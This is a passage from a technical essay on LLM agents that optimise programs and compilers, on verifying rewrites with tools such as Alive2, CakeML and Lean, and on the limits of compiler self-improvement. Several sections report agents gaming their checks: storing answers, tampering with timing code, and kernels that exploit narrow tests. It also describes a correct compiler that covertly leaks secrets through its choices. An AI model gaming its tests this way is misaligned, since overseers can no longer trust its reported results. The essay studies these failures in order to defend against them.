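The inner loop looks at one binary digit at a time. If *k* is a million, it runs about 19 million times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, replaced both loops with a calculation that handles each digit position once. Counting up from 0, the last digit goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the one before it goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and in general the digit worth *p* is 0 for *p* numbers and then 1 for *p* numbers. The number of 1s in that position is therefore

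*p* × ⌊*k*/2*p*⌋ + max(0, (*k* mod 2*p*) − *p* + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *k* = 5, the three positions contain 3, 2 and 2 ones, which add up to 7. For a million, the new program needs 20 rounds. This improves the growth rate, as replacing `add2` with `add1` did.

Given LLVM's intermediate representation of the same program, the model made a smaller change, replacing only the inner loop with a bit-counting operation that many processors can carry out in one instruction. LLVM had not introduced this operation itself, but after the model added it, LLVM vectorised the outer loop.

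### The working loop

A language model produces only text, so an agent scaffold has to do the rest. This is the ordinary code around the model that gives it prompts, tools and a working loop. Scaffolds differ, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Profile the program to find out where it spends its time, or start from a loop or function that the user has chosen.
2. Give the model the code and the measurements, and ask for a change.
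3. Compile the new version and return any error messages.
4. Run tests that compare its output with the original's.
5. Time the versions that pass.
6. Add the results to the prompt and repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the fastest version that passed.

Evolutionary systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keep many versions of a program and prompt the model to build on the best ones. Most scaffolds check correctness with tests, which a wrong program can still pass.

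The feedback has to be specific. In the vectorisation tests by Deo and colleagues, the model often broke the program's logic when trying to satisfy one of Clang's vague standard messages.

### Letting the compiler apply the changes

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes ComPilot, a system from New York University Abu Dhabi in which the model chooses from nine loop transformations and writes no code. The transformations include tiling, swapping two loops and dividing a loop among processor cores. The model receives a group of loops with neutral variable names, together with their running time. It then proposes a schedule, which is a list of transformations and their settings.

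A research compiler called Tiramisu analyses which steps of the loops depend on each other and rejects any schedule that would break a dependence. It applies the others and times the result, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the program incorrect. Only 36% of the model's suggestions ran. Another 31% were malformed, and 33% would have changed the program's results. In one example, unrolling a loop four times (copying its body so that it repeats less often) reduced the speed to 0.88 times the original, while tiling two loops and unrolling one of them raised it to 1.83 times.

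Merouani and colleagues tested ComPilot on PolyBench, a set of 30 small numerical programs, each with five input sizes. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly cheap Google model, and let it try 30 schedules per run. The geometric mean speed-up was 2.66 times for a single run and 3.54 times for the best of five runs. In a geometric mean, one program that becomes twice as fast and another that becomes half as fast cancel out.

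Speedups varied widely around these averages. In single runs, half of the 150 cases sped up by a factor of at least 1.24, and the top tenth by more than 23. The largest speedup was a factor of 339, on a machine that could run 48 threads at once. Dividing the work perfectly among those threads would account for a factor of 48, so better use of memory must have contributed too. Programs with complicated dependences, such as Cholesky factorisation of a matrix, sped up by almost nothing.

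The original programs are a weak baseline because nobody had tuned or parallelised them. A stronger baseline is Pluto, an established optimiser for such loops. Like ComPilot, it tiles and parallelises them, but it picks its transformations with a formula, without running the program. ComPilot's best-of-five results were 2.94 times faster than Pluto's on average. Much of this lead came from small inputs, for which Pluto's changes often slowed the program down. If Pluto's users had kept the original program whenever it was faster, ComPilot's results would have been 1.78 times faster than theirs. On the largest inputs, ComPilot's programs ran at only 0.82 times the speed of Pluto's, even though ComPilot had tried up to 150 schedules for each.

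Merouani and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without results from its earlier attempts, the model's average speedup in a single run fell from 2.66 to 2.01 times. Leaving out the description of the processor made no significant difference, perhaps because the timings already contained the useful information. When the model wrote the new C code itself, the speedups were about 15% smaller, and 17.6% of the faster versions gave wrong results on new inputs.

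### Rare large gains

Mikek and colleagues' ACCLAIM system gives the model more freedom. One agent rewrites C source code, another rewrites LLVM's intermediate representation, and a third rewrites assembly, the readable form of machine code. A guiding agent decides which of them to call and when to run each part of Clang, and it can start again from the source code. A testing agent writes a script that generates inputs of widely different sizes, since a program whose running time grows more slowly with input size may look no faster on small inputs.

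The researchers tested ACCLAIM on 100 programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. They drew these from problems whose fastest and slowest solutions differed by at least 10% in running time, so that there was probably something to improve. The baseline was Clang at a high optimisation setting. They also tried versions of the system that could rewrite at only one level:

| Version | Mean speed-up | Median | 75th percentile | 99th percentile |
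|---|---|---|---|---|
| C source only | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 2.98 |
| Intermediate representation only | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Assembly only | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| All levels (ACCLAIM) | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 16.97 |

Most programs gained little, but one that finds a path through a grid with blocked squares became 1,384 times faster. The original allocated memory separately for each row. ACCLAIM changed it to allocate the whole grid at once and simplified the search. Allocating memory for a thousand rows takes very little time, so the changes to the search probably account for most of the gain.

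That program raises the average considerably, as the mean speed-up for the other 99 is about 1.16. ACCLAIM's median is also slightly below that of the version that rewrites only C, so these results are weak evidence that working at several levels helps. They are better evidence that most of the gain comes from source code, where a program's purpose is easiest to recognise.

The lower levels occasionally helped. In one program, LLVM estimated that a multiplication by 7 was not worth replacing. The agent replaced it with a shift that multiplies by 8, followed by a subtraction, which raised the program's overall speed-up from 1.06 to 1.16 times.

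About half of the versions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote passed their tests. Repeated correction worked better than generating many versions at once. With a smaller budget, four rounds of feedback on one version at a time gave an average speed-up of 1.19 times, while one round with four versions gave 1.11 times. The full system can make 72 requests for new code to optimise a single program. A gain of a few per cent can justify that much computation for software that runs billions of times, but not for a program that runs once.

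### Facts that the compiler can't establish

Compilers often leave code unoptimised because they lack a fact about it, such as where `k` points in the earlier `scale` example. A programmer might learn this from the documentation or from the way other functions call `scale`. *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find and use such facts.

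Their 120 test cases fall into three groups. Cases in the first group depend on low-level facts, such as two arrays never overlapping or a loop always running the same number of times. Those in the second depend on a property of the data, such as a list being sorted or a matrix having nonzero entries only on its diagonal. In the third, a series of loops carries out a familiar operation, such as computing running totals, for which a faster method exists.

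The models received each program with material such as its callers, tests and documentation. They had to state the missing fact, cite the evidence for it and change the source code accordingly. If the fact might not always hold, the new code could check it at run time and fall back on the original. Each model answered every case five times and could not compile or time any code.

The researchers compared each answer with the fastest of three builds of the original program, which used ordinary, link-time and profile-guided optimisation respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave correct answers in 94.8% of attempts and made the program at least 5% faster in 83.3%. It succeeded at least once in 93.3% of the cases. DeepSeek-V4 Pro produced a correct speed-up of at least 5% in 63.8% of attempts, and Llama 3.3, a much older model, did so in 5.8%.

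Jiang and colleagues included a case only if they already had a rewrite that made it at least 5% faster. The results therefore show that a strong model can usually find an improvement when one exists, but not how often ordinary code contains one. The researchers wrote 100 of the cases themselves and took 20 from scientific software. Among correct answers, the median speed-up ranged from 1.95 to 7.29 times on their own cases and from 1.04 to 1.29 times on the scientific software, depending on the model.

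### Whole repositories

In a large project, an agent must first find the code that makes a task slow. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 tasks, each based on a speed improvement that programmers had already made to one of ten software projects. The agent receives a slow script and the project as it was before the improvement. The instructions, given on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, require the agent to preserve the project's behaviour and to make general improvements that don't depend on the script's particular inputs.

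An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the human programmer's speed-up. If the programmer made a script ten times faster, a version that is nine times faster fails. An agent can therefore make useful improvements and still score low.

The best agent solved fewer than 5% of the tasks when GSO appeared in May 2025. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25%. In an update on these results, GSO (2025) said that earlier models had often patched symptoms or stuck to their first idea, while the newer ones explored more and tested their changes sooner. By July 2026, the scores on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* page included these:

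| Model | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.1% |
| o3 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |

The top three are only about four tasks apart, and newer models have since replaced them. Some agents cheat to raise their scores, for instance by storing answers or interfering with the timing code, so GSO also publishes scores with a penalty for the cheating it detects.

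*SWE-fficiency*, a larger benchmark, has 498 tasks from nine Python projects, including the numerical libraries NumPy, pandas and SciPy. It gives partial credit by dividing the agent's speed-up by the expert's. If the expert makes a task ten times faster and the agent makes it twice as fast, the ratio is 0.2. When the benchmark came out in late 2025, agents averaged less than 0.15. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page listed only MiniMax M3, an openly available model, with a score of 0.348. The best current agents may do considerably better, since the page didn't cover any others.

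Newer benchmarks also allow agents more time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, from September 2026, allows up to 20 hours for each of its 34 tasks, some of which are in performance engineering.

### Code for graphics processors

Here, a kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Writing a fast one is difficult because the programmer must divide the work among thousands of threads and decide which data to keep in the processor's small, fast memories. Kernels are also convenient for agents to optimise because they are short, easy to time, and usually have a working reference version.

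KernelBench, which Anne Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025, contains 250 tasks taken from machine-learning programs in PyTorch, a widely used Python library. A language model has to replace the PyTorch operations with its own code. The benchmark measures how many of the model's programs are both correct and faster than the original by a chosen factor. At first, the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of the tasks.

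Several groups then trained models specifically for this work. The company Cognition used reinforcement learning to train its model Kevin, which wrote a kernel, received the test results and tried again over several rounds. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82% and their average speed from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch. PyTorch normally runs its operations one at a time, so combining neighbouring operations into one kernel is a fairly easy way to save time. PyTorch's own compiler, which does this automatically, would be a harder baseline.

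These figures come from 2025 and are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 perform. Mikek and colleagues suggest extending their method to GPUs, where code also passes through several intermediate forms before it reaches the processor.

### Adding optimisations to LLVM

Speeding up one program benefits only that program, while a new compiler rule can speed up every program that contains the pattern it rewrites. Xu and colleagues gave agents 19 missing LLVM optimisations to implement, then checked the agents' work much more thoroughly than LLVM's usual tests do. For each task, they generated up to 1,000 variations of the test code. They checked each result with Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that an LLVM rewrite is correct, and estimated its running time.

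Nearly all the agents' changes compiled. With three attempts per task, the best agent for correctness, which used GPT-5.4, produced a change that neither broke nor slowed any variation in 79% of the tasks. The best agent for speed, which used Gemini 3 Flash, matched or beat the human developer's version on every variation in 42% of the tasks. The most common fault was an overly narrow rule, usually one that covered the example in the bug report but not similar cases. Every agent did this in at least nine of the 19 tasks.

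The agents also found improvements that the developers had missed. One task was to simplify the sum of several copies of the same number. If the number has only one bit, arithmetic wraps round at 2, so the sum of eight copies is always 0. Some agents' versions returned 0 immediately, while the human version counted bits. LLVM's test required the exact instructions from the human version, so it rejected the better answer. Xu and colleagues proposed a correction, which LLVM's developers accepted.

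Human developers' rules were also imperfect. Their changes slowed down some of the variations in nine of the tasks, although Alive2 found no incorrect rewrites in those changes.

### A C compiler written by agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler that a team of Claude agents had written in Rust. According to Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, 16 agents working in parallel produced about 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors.

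Carlini reported that the compiler's output, even with all its optimisations switched on, was less efficient than GCC's with optimisation switched off. Optimisation often makes C programs several times faster, so the compiler's code was probably much slower than GCC's fully optimised code.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, read the compiler's code and development history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called it a milestone and compared it to an early version of a compiler by a strong team of undergraduates. The agents had kept a consistent design across a large system, which earlier coding tools could not do. But Lattner saw "nothing novel in this implementation", whose design closely followed LLVM and GCC.

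He also found signs that the agents had worked towards passing the tests rather than finding general solutions, and thought the compiler would handle programs outside its test suite poorly. Reports in its bug tracker seemed to confirm this. The agents that wrote overly narrow rules for LLVM had a similar weakness.

Lattner runs Modular, a company that develops AI software and expects its own engineers to use coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He explains the compiler's strengths and weaknesses by arguing that agents do best when they can measure success, for example by compiling a program, passing a test or reducing a running time. Past advances in compilers often came from new ways of representing programs, and he points out that no test suite exists for an idea nobody has had yet.

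## Proving that a rewritten program still does the same thing

Language models can write new versions of a program much faster than people can check them, so automatic rewriting is only as reliable as the automatic check behind it. Small risks also add up when a system rewrites its own output many times. If each accepted rewrite has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, there is about a 63% chance that 100 rewrites will introduce at least one. If each version is checked only against the previous one, an early error can become the standard, and a later version that repairs it will fail the check.

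### How optimisers get past tests

A test compares two programs on only a few inputs, so they may still differ on others. An agent rewarded for speed can gain by skipping work that the tests don't cover. Ye and colleagues cite an apparent sixfold speed-up that came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) lists tricks that have made kernels look faster in timing tests. Some kernels reuse the memory that holds an earlier result, some rely on the input never changing, and some return an unfinished result so that the clock stops before the real work starts.

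The usual tests of machine-written kernels are also narrow. KernelBench runs a kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size and accepts it if the results are close enough to PyTorch's. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that a kernel that handles the end of an array wrongly can pass at that size and fail at others. When nine of 24 kernels were given deliberate errors, more varied tests caught all nine and rejected no correct kernels. This doesn't show how common such faults are in practice, because the errors were planted.

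Shah and Shrestha looked for faults in 2,638 kernels from a public collection of training examples. The collection had no separate record of correctness, so they counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speed-up. Some of their checks allow for rounding, while others are exact, such as whether a kernel gives identical results on five runs. They found that 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, failed an exact check or didn't run at all.

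Of these, 868 failed the same check, which uses inputs containing infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as 0/0). The PyTorch original passes these values on, but the kernels replaced some of them with ordinary numbers. Without this check, the failure rate falls to 8.7%. The kernels may never have been meant to support such inputs, but Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, and that hiding a NaN turns a visible error into silent data corruption. If we also count kernels that failed the checks with a rounding allowance, 62.1% have at least one fault, or 42.9% without the NaN check.

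KernelBench's usual test accepted 1,487 kernels that had failed one of these checks, and rejected only 14 that had passed them all. One accepted kernel multiplied matrices 4.04 times faster than the original because it put its result in the same piece of memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result. The audit counted faults regardless of cause, so it doesn't show how often an agent exploited the tests.

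### Checking one translation at a time

A proof can cover every input. Translation validation compares a function before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that the change was correct. Each change needs its own proof, but nobody has to prove the compiler's own code correct. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) consider such a proof impractical for LLVM in *Alive2*, since LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++.

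Alive2 checks whether the new version of a function refines the old one. Leaving aside some details of LLVM, this means that the new version must return the same result wherever the old one is defined, and may do anything where the old one is undefined. Alive2 turns both versions into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that violates this rule. Requiring the versions to be equal would be too strict, because compilers make use of undefined behaviour. For example, a compiler may replace the earlier test `x + 1 > x` with "true", but may not replace "true" with the test, because the test is undefined for the largest integer.

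Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests and reported 47 new bugs. Some were ordinary mistakes, but others came from disagreements about what LLVM's instructions meant. One combination of an instruction and an undefined value had at least five possible meanings, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. The combined result could therefore be a wrong program even when each part was correct under the meaning it assumed.

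Alive2 follows loops only up to a fixed number of steps. Suppose a loop counts its steps in a 32-bit number, and an optimiser changes this to an 8-bit number, which returns to zero after 255. A validator that follows only eight steps misses the error. Since no method can decide equivalence for all programs, every automatic validator has to miss some errors, raise false alarms or sometimes give up. *Gauntlet* (2020) notes that there are usually more false alarms than compiler developers will tolerate. Alive2's developers chose to miss some errors rather than raise false alarms.

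Alive2 also fails to verify some changes that look simple. For unsigned 32-bit integers, (*x*/*y*) × *y* is never larger than *x* when division rounds down. Alive2 couldn't confirm this in two hours, but the system in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did so in less than six minutes. Lean is a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs, and a small proof checker checks every step of a proof. A language model can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust the model, because the checker rejects incorrect proofs.

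Lean proofs can cover loops of any length by induction. One of Liao and colleagues' examples divides *n* by *a*, then counts how many times it can subtract *b* from the result. The optimised version calculates *n*/(*a* × *b*) directly. If *x* is what remains and *q* is the count so far, the proof uses the fact that

*q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ = ⌊*n*/(*a* × *b*)⌋

before every step. It holds at the start, when *q* is 0 and *x* is ⌊*n*/*a*⌋. Each step adds 1 to *q* and lowers ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ by 1, so the sum stays the same. The loop stops when *x* is smaller than *b*, which leaves *q* equal to the answer. Finding such a fact, called a loop invariant, is the hard part, and here the language model found it.

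The system proved all 74 correct rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. But it typically needed about eight minutes for each of 15 correct rewrites that took Alive2 less than a second. It handles only integer operations, and it handles loops only if they have one simple form and the new version has no loop.

### Compilers with a proof

The alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct, so that one proof covers every program it compiles. Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, doubt that anyone can do this for a compiler like LLVM, because it is too hard to recover the underlying algorithms from its code. Researchers instead write new compilers designed to be proved correct.

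The best-known compiler with a proof that it preserves what programs do is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports that tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, found errors only in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, but found wrong translations in every other compiler tested. Each optimisation in CompCert needs a proof, so it has far fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, and the programs it compiles run somewhat slower.

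CompCert translates C but isn't written in C, so it can't compile itself. CakeML, a verified compiler for a large subset of Standard ML, can. An ordinary verified compiler has a chicken-and-egg problem, because its developers need another compiler to turn it into machine code, and that one may contain errors. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, describes how the CakeML team avoided this:

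1. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, a theorem prover, and proved that it translates every program correctly.
2. A tool turned this function into a CakeML program and proved that the program computes the same function.
3. HOL4 applied the function to that program by logical steps, without running any compiled version of it. The result was machine code.

The theorem from the first step applies to the third, because the compiler was translating a CakeML program like any other. Together the steps prove that the machine code itself is a correct compiler. By 2019 this proof covered translation through 12 intermediate languages (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, 2019).

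Users still have to trust the mathematical model of the processor and the theorem prover. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that verifying the prover with itself doesn't remove the need for trust, because a fault in the prover might let it wrongly prove itself correct. As of 2019, CakeML couldn't run HOL4, the prover used to verify it, according to *Metamath Zero* (2019), although it could run a simpler verified prover, Candle.

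### Agents that prove their own rewrites

A verified compiler can make only the improvements its developers have proved correct in advance. In October 2026 Ye and colleagues let a language-model agent devise its own improvements but required it to prove them correct. The agent receives a function *f* in Lean and must produce a faster function *g* and a proof that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x*. Nobody has to write a specification, because the old function serves as one.

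Lean checks the proof in a fresh copy of the project, where the agent can't alter the original function. The rules forbid new axioms. They also forbid attaching other compiled code to the function, since the agent could otherwise prove one program and run another. Ye and colleagues still trust Lean's compiler to translate the proved function correctly. The proof doesn't cover speed, so they measure that separately.

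The experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol and 189 short functions from Verina, a collection of Lean programming tasks. One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which means the longest series of rising numbers left after deleting some elements from a list. For `[3, 1, 2, 5]` the answer is 3, from 1, 2 and 5. In the notation of the earlier examples, the original is roughly:

```
longest([], prev)     = 0
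longest(x : xs, prev) = if prev < x
                        then max(1 + longest(xs, x), longest(xs, prev))
                        else longest(xs, prev)
```

Here `prev` is the last number chosen. It starts as `none`, which counts as smaller than any number. At every element that it could choose, the program tries both taking it and skipping it. On a rising list of 30 numbers, that gives 2³⁰, or more than a billion, combinations. The agent replaced this with dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems and reuses them:

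```
table([])     = []
table(x : xs) = let t = table(xs) in (x, 1 + best(t, x)) : t

best([], prev)          = 0
best((v, n) : es, prev) = if prev < v then max(n, best(es, prev))
                          else best(es, prev)
```

The table pairs each number with the length of the longest rising series that starts at that number. For `[3, 1, 2, 5]`, the pairs are (3, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (5, 1). The call `best(table(xs), none)` picks the largest length. For 30 numbers, the new program examines 465 table entries. On the test inputs, the total time fell from 1.424 seconds to 0.0003 seconds, a speed-up of about 4,470 times.

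The two programs work in such different ways that comparing them step by step gets nowhere. The theorem only concerns the case in which `prev` is `none`, but the agent had to prove something more general:

`best(table(xs), prev) = longest(xs, prev)` for every list `xs` and every `prev`

For an empty list, both sides are 0. For `x : xs`, unfolding `table` and `best` gives the definition of `longest`, but with `best(table(xs), x)` and `best(table(xs), prev)` in place of `longest(xs, x)` and `longest(xs, prev)`. If the claim holds for `xs` and every `prev`, the corresponding calls are equal. An induction restricted to `prev = none` would fail, because taking an element changes `prev` to `x`.

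The agent found a faster version, proved equivalent to the original, for 156 of the 189 functions. The geometric mean speed-up was 1.85 times, but the median was only 1.12, because a few huge gains raise the mean. The largest, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula, and without that one function the mean would be about 1.74. Only 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The originals were also easy to improve, since they were written for correctness and mostly used lists.

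Some of the small gains may be noise. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the measured speeds of paired identical programs differed by an average factor of 1.12, the same as Ye and colleagues' own median gain. To guard against this, they ran the old and new versions alternately in nine paired trials.

Few complete applications exist in Lean, so the team had other agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. On 17 of these translations, the optimising agent produced 92 proved rewrites, which made the functions concerned 1.86 times faster on average. The applications became only 1.12 times faster on average. That is roughly what Amdahl's law gives if the rewritten functions took up a quarter of the running time. The rest included reading and writing files, which these proofs can't cover because Lean doesn't define what the outside world does.

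Even after optimisation, the Lean applications ran at about 0.15 times the speed of the original programs. The proofs show that the new Lean code does the same thing as the old Lean code, but only tests check the old Lean code against the original C or Go program. Over all 40 programs that the team translated, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals had passed. For the file archiver 7-Zip, the figure was 62.7%.

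The experiment does show that an agent can change an algorithm and prove the change correct. If developers judge a rewrite by tests, they can't safely show the agent the test inputs, because it could store the answers. A proof that covers every input prevents this cheating, and the agent could then use the samples only to decide which cases to make fast.

### Trusting a compiler that compiles itself

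Checking one rewrite is easier than trusting the result of many. In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a self-hosting compiler can pass on a fault that appears nowhere in its source code. An attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Add a rule to the compiler's source code, so that whenever it compiles the login program, it also inserts a secret password.
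2. Add a second rule, so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules.
3. Compile this source code and install the resulting compiler.
4. Restore the original source code.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong. Recompiling the clean source any number of times doesn't help, because the installed compiler inserts both rules again each time. An analyst can find the fault only by examining the machine code.

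If a compiler is verified, its correctness also passes from one round to the next. Let *S* be the source code of a compiler, and suppose we have proved that any compiler that behaves like *S* translates every program correctly. Let *B*₀ be machine code that behaves like *S*. Compiling *S* with *B*₀ produces *B*₁, which also behaves like *S* because *B*₀ translates correctly. By the same argument, *B*₂, which *B*₁ produces from *S*, is correct, and so is every later version. This removes the 1% risk per round in the earlier calculation, leaving only the risk that the proof's assumptions are wrong.

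This induction needs a correct *B*₀ to start with, and CakeML's method provides one. In CakeML, a hidden rule for login programs would contradict the theorem about the machine code. An attacker would have to tamper with something outside the proof, such as the theorem prover.

### Chlipala's proposal

In 2026 Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on formal verification, proposed using such compilers to study safe self-improvement. His challenge is to build a compiler that can compile itself, uses large-scale parallel computing to search many possible programs, and has a proof that it meets all the requirements that turn out to matter. Existing verified compilers search relatively little, and few use much parallelism.

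Chlipala argues that compilers suit this purpose because they already help to improve themselves, have a clear definition of correctness and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He uses hackers as a stand-in for a hostile superintelligence, since both look for behaviour that a system's designers failed to rule out. Researchers have decades of experience proving that software resists particular kinds of attack.

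He also warns that a correct compiler can still do harm. The usual specification has to allow any output program that behaves like the input, so that developers can add new optimisations. But a company might run a compiler for many customers who want to keep their source code secret. When two instructions can go in either order, the compiler could choose the order according to one bit of another customer's code. Every output would be correct, but a customer who knew the scheme could read that code from a series of outputs.

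Even when the compiler's output is fully predictable, the time taken to produce it may still depend on somebody else's secret. And even if the total time is always the same, another program on the same machine may be able to observe when the compiler writes to memory. A proof protects against these leaks only if it accounts for both the total time and the timing of memory writes.

As a remedy, Chlipala suggests defining a set of safe, fixed behaviours and letting the system choose one. In his words, it then "gets to surprise us exactly once". His group has used a similar approach to prove that a compiler introduces no timing leaks, by requiring that its choices depend only on information that isn't secret. For AI systems in general, he imagines a set in which every option respects human rights. That is much harder to prove than the compiler case, because nobody has a formal definition of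 respecting human rights.

### When the function is supposed to change

A proof of equivalence can't be used when a rewrite is meant to change what the program computes. Adding an optimisation to the CakeML compiler, for example, changes the machine code it produces, so the old and new compilers aren't equivalent. The developers can still prove the new compiler correct, because the definition of correct compilation doesn't depend on the old one. But they need a new proof for the changed source code, and they have to measure whether the compiled programs run faster.

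Ye and colleagues suggest relaxing equality in some cases, for instance by allowing small differences in floating-point results. They warn that a looser requirement may let a rewrite drop behaviour that other code relies on. But exact equality requires a rewrite to preserve the original's mistakes.

Further training is supposed to change a language model's answers, just as a new scoring formula is supposed to change the chess program's, so neither equality nor a looser version of it is a useful standard. Unless developers can define "better" formally, as a Gödel machine requires, they have to rely on benchmarks and other tests, which an optimiser can learn to exploit.

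## What happens when an optimiser improves its own code

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used compilers to explain why a program that improves itself may not keep improving. His argument has four steps:

1. An optimising compiler must preserve what a program computes.
2. A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code.
3. The optimised compiler therefore gives the same output as the old one for every input, only sooner.
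4. The compiler's source code is one of those inputs, so compiling it a second time gives the same machine code as the first time.

Let *B*₀ be a slow build of the compiler, and let *B*₁ be the build that *B*₀ produces from the compiler's source code. Then

*B*₂ = *B*₁(source) = *B*₀(source) = *B*₁

GCC's developers test the compiler by having it compile itself. They build GCC with whatever compiler the machine already has, use that build to compile GCC again, and then use the second build to compile it a third time. The second and third builds have to be identical, and any difference points to a bug.

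The compiler gains speed only once, because running faster doesn't help it find further improvements. BOLT, for example, made Clang 15% faster without changing the code that Clang produces.

### A compiler that runs out of time

Yudkowsky himself pointed out an exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations for one hour and then applies whatever it has found. A faster build of this compiler gets through more of the search in that hour, so its output can differ from that of the slower build.

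In one example, the first round of optimisation makes the compiler 20% faster. In the second round it searches 1.2 times as much, which raises the total gain over the original to 1.2 × 20% = 24%. The third round raises the total to 1.24 × 20% = 24.8%, and with further rounds it levels off at 25%.

Let *S* be the compiler's speed relative to the original build, and let *g* be the gain from an hour's search at the original speed. Each round starts again from the source code, so

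new *S* = 1 + *g* × old *S*

When the speed stops changing, the old and new values are the same:

*S* = 1 + *gS*, so *S* = 1/(1 − *g*)

With *g* = 0.2, this gives 1.25. With *g* = 0.5 the compiler ends up twice as fast, and with *g* = 0.9 ten times as fast. If *g* is 1 or more, the speed has no finite limit. At exactly 1, it rises to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases fewer than one new neutron on average.

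A value of 1 is hard to reach, because the search must double the compiler's speed in its first hour and keep finding improvements at the same rate after that. Real programs run out of possible improvements. The fastest matrix multiplication program in Leiserson's example could have run at most 2.4 times faster on the same machine.

Only gains that help the search itself count towards *g*, so a compiler could make other programs ten times faster and still have a *g* close to zero. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that people would use better tools to build better tools. He guessed that computers gave people like Engelbart an advantage of about 10%. The economist Robin Hanson objected that computers had surely raised office workers' productivity by more than that since the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the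 part of the gain that people could use to make still better tools.

Production compilers mostly limit their work by counting steps rather than seconds, so that the same source code gives the same result on any machine. Tools that stop at a time limit, including many that use equality saturation, can give different results on different machines.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

Yudkowsky called it unrealistic to assume that twice as much search brings twice the gain. The table compares this linear rule with two others, which are illustrations and come neither from Yudkowsky nor from measurements. It gives the speed at which the compiler levels off:

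| Rule | What it assumes | *g* = 0.2 | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 1 + *g*√*S* | Four times the search doubles the gain | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.62 |
| *S* = 1 + *gS* | Twice the search doubles the gain | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2 | No limit |
| *S* = 1 + *gS*² | Twice the search quadruples the gain | 1.38 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The square-root rule describes a search that finds the easy improvements early. The speed always levels off, because the equation for the limit *S* has a solution for every *g*, √*S* = (*g* + √(*g*² + 4))/2. The limit can still be high, at about 102 times the original speed when *g* is 10.

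The squared rule describes improvements that make further ones easier to find. For example, inlining exposes constants that the compiler can then fold. Rearranging the rule gives *gS*² − *S* + 1 = 0, which has a real solution only if 1 − 4*g* is at least zero. The speed therefore levels off only if *g* is at most 0.25.

Just above that value, the gains shrink at first and then grow, so a short run of shrinking gains doesn't prove that a process will stop. With *g* = 0.3, the first four rounds add 0.30, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.17 to the speed. The fifth adds 0.18, and after 14 rounds the compiler is about 2,300 times as fast as at the start.

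Existing search tools suggest that an optimiser gains little from making itself faster. In the earlier example of exhaustive search with 100 instruction forms, doubling the speed lengthens the programs that can be searched by only 0.15 of an instruction, which is worse than the square-root rule in the long run. But that search tries every program, and a system that learned which programs to try could do better.

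### EURISKO

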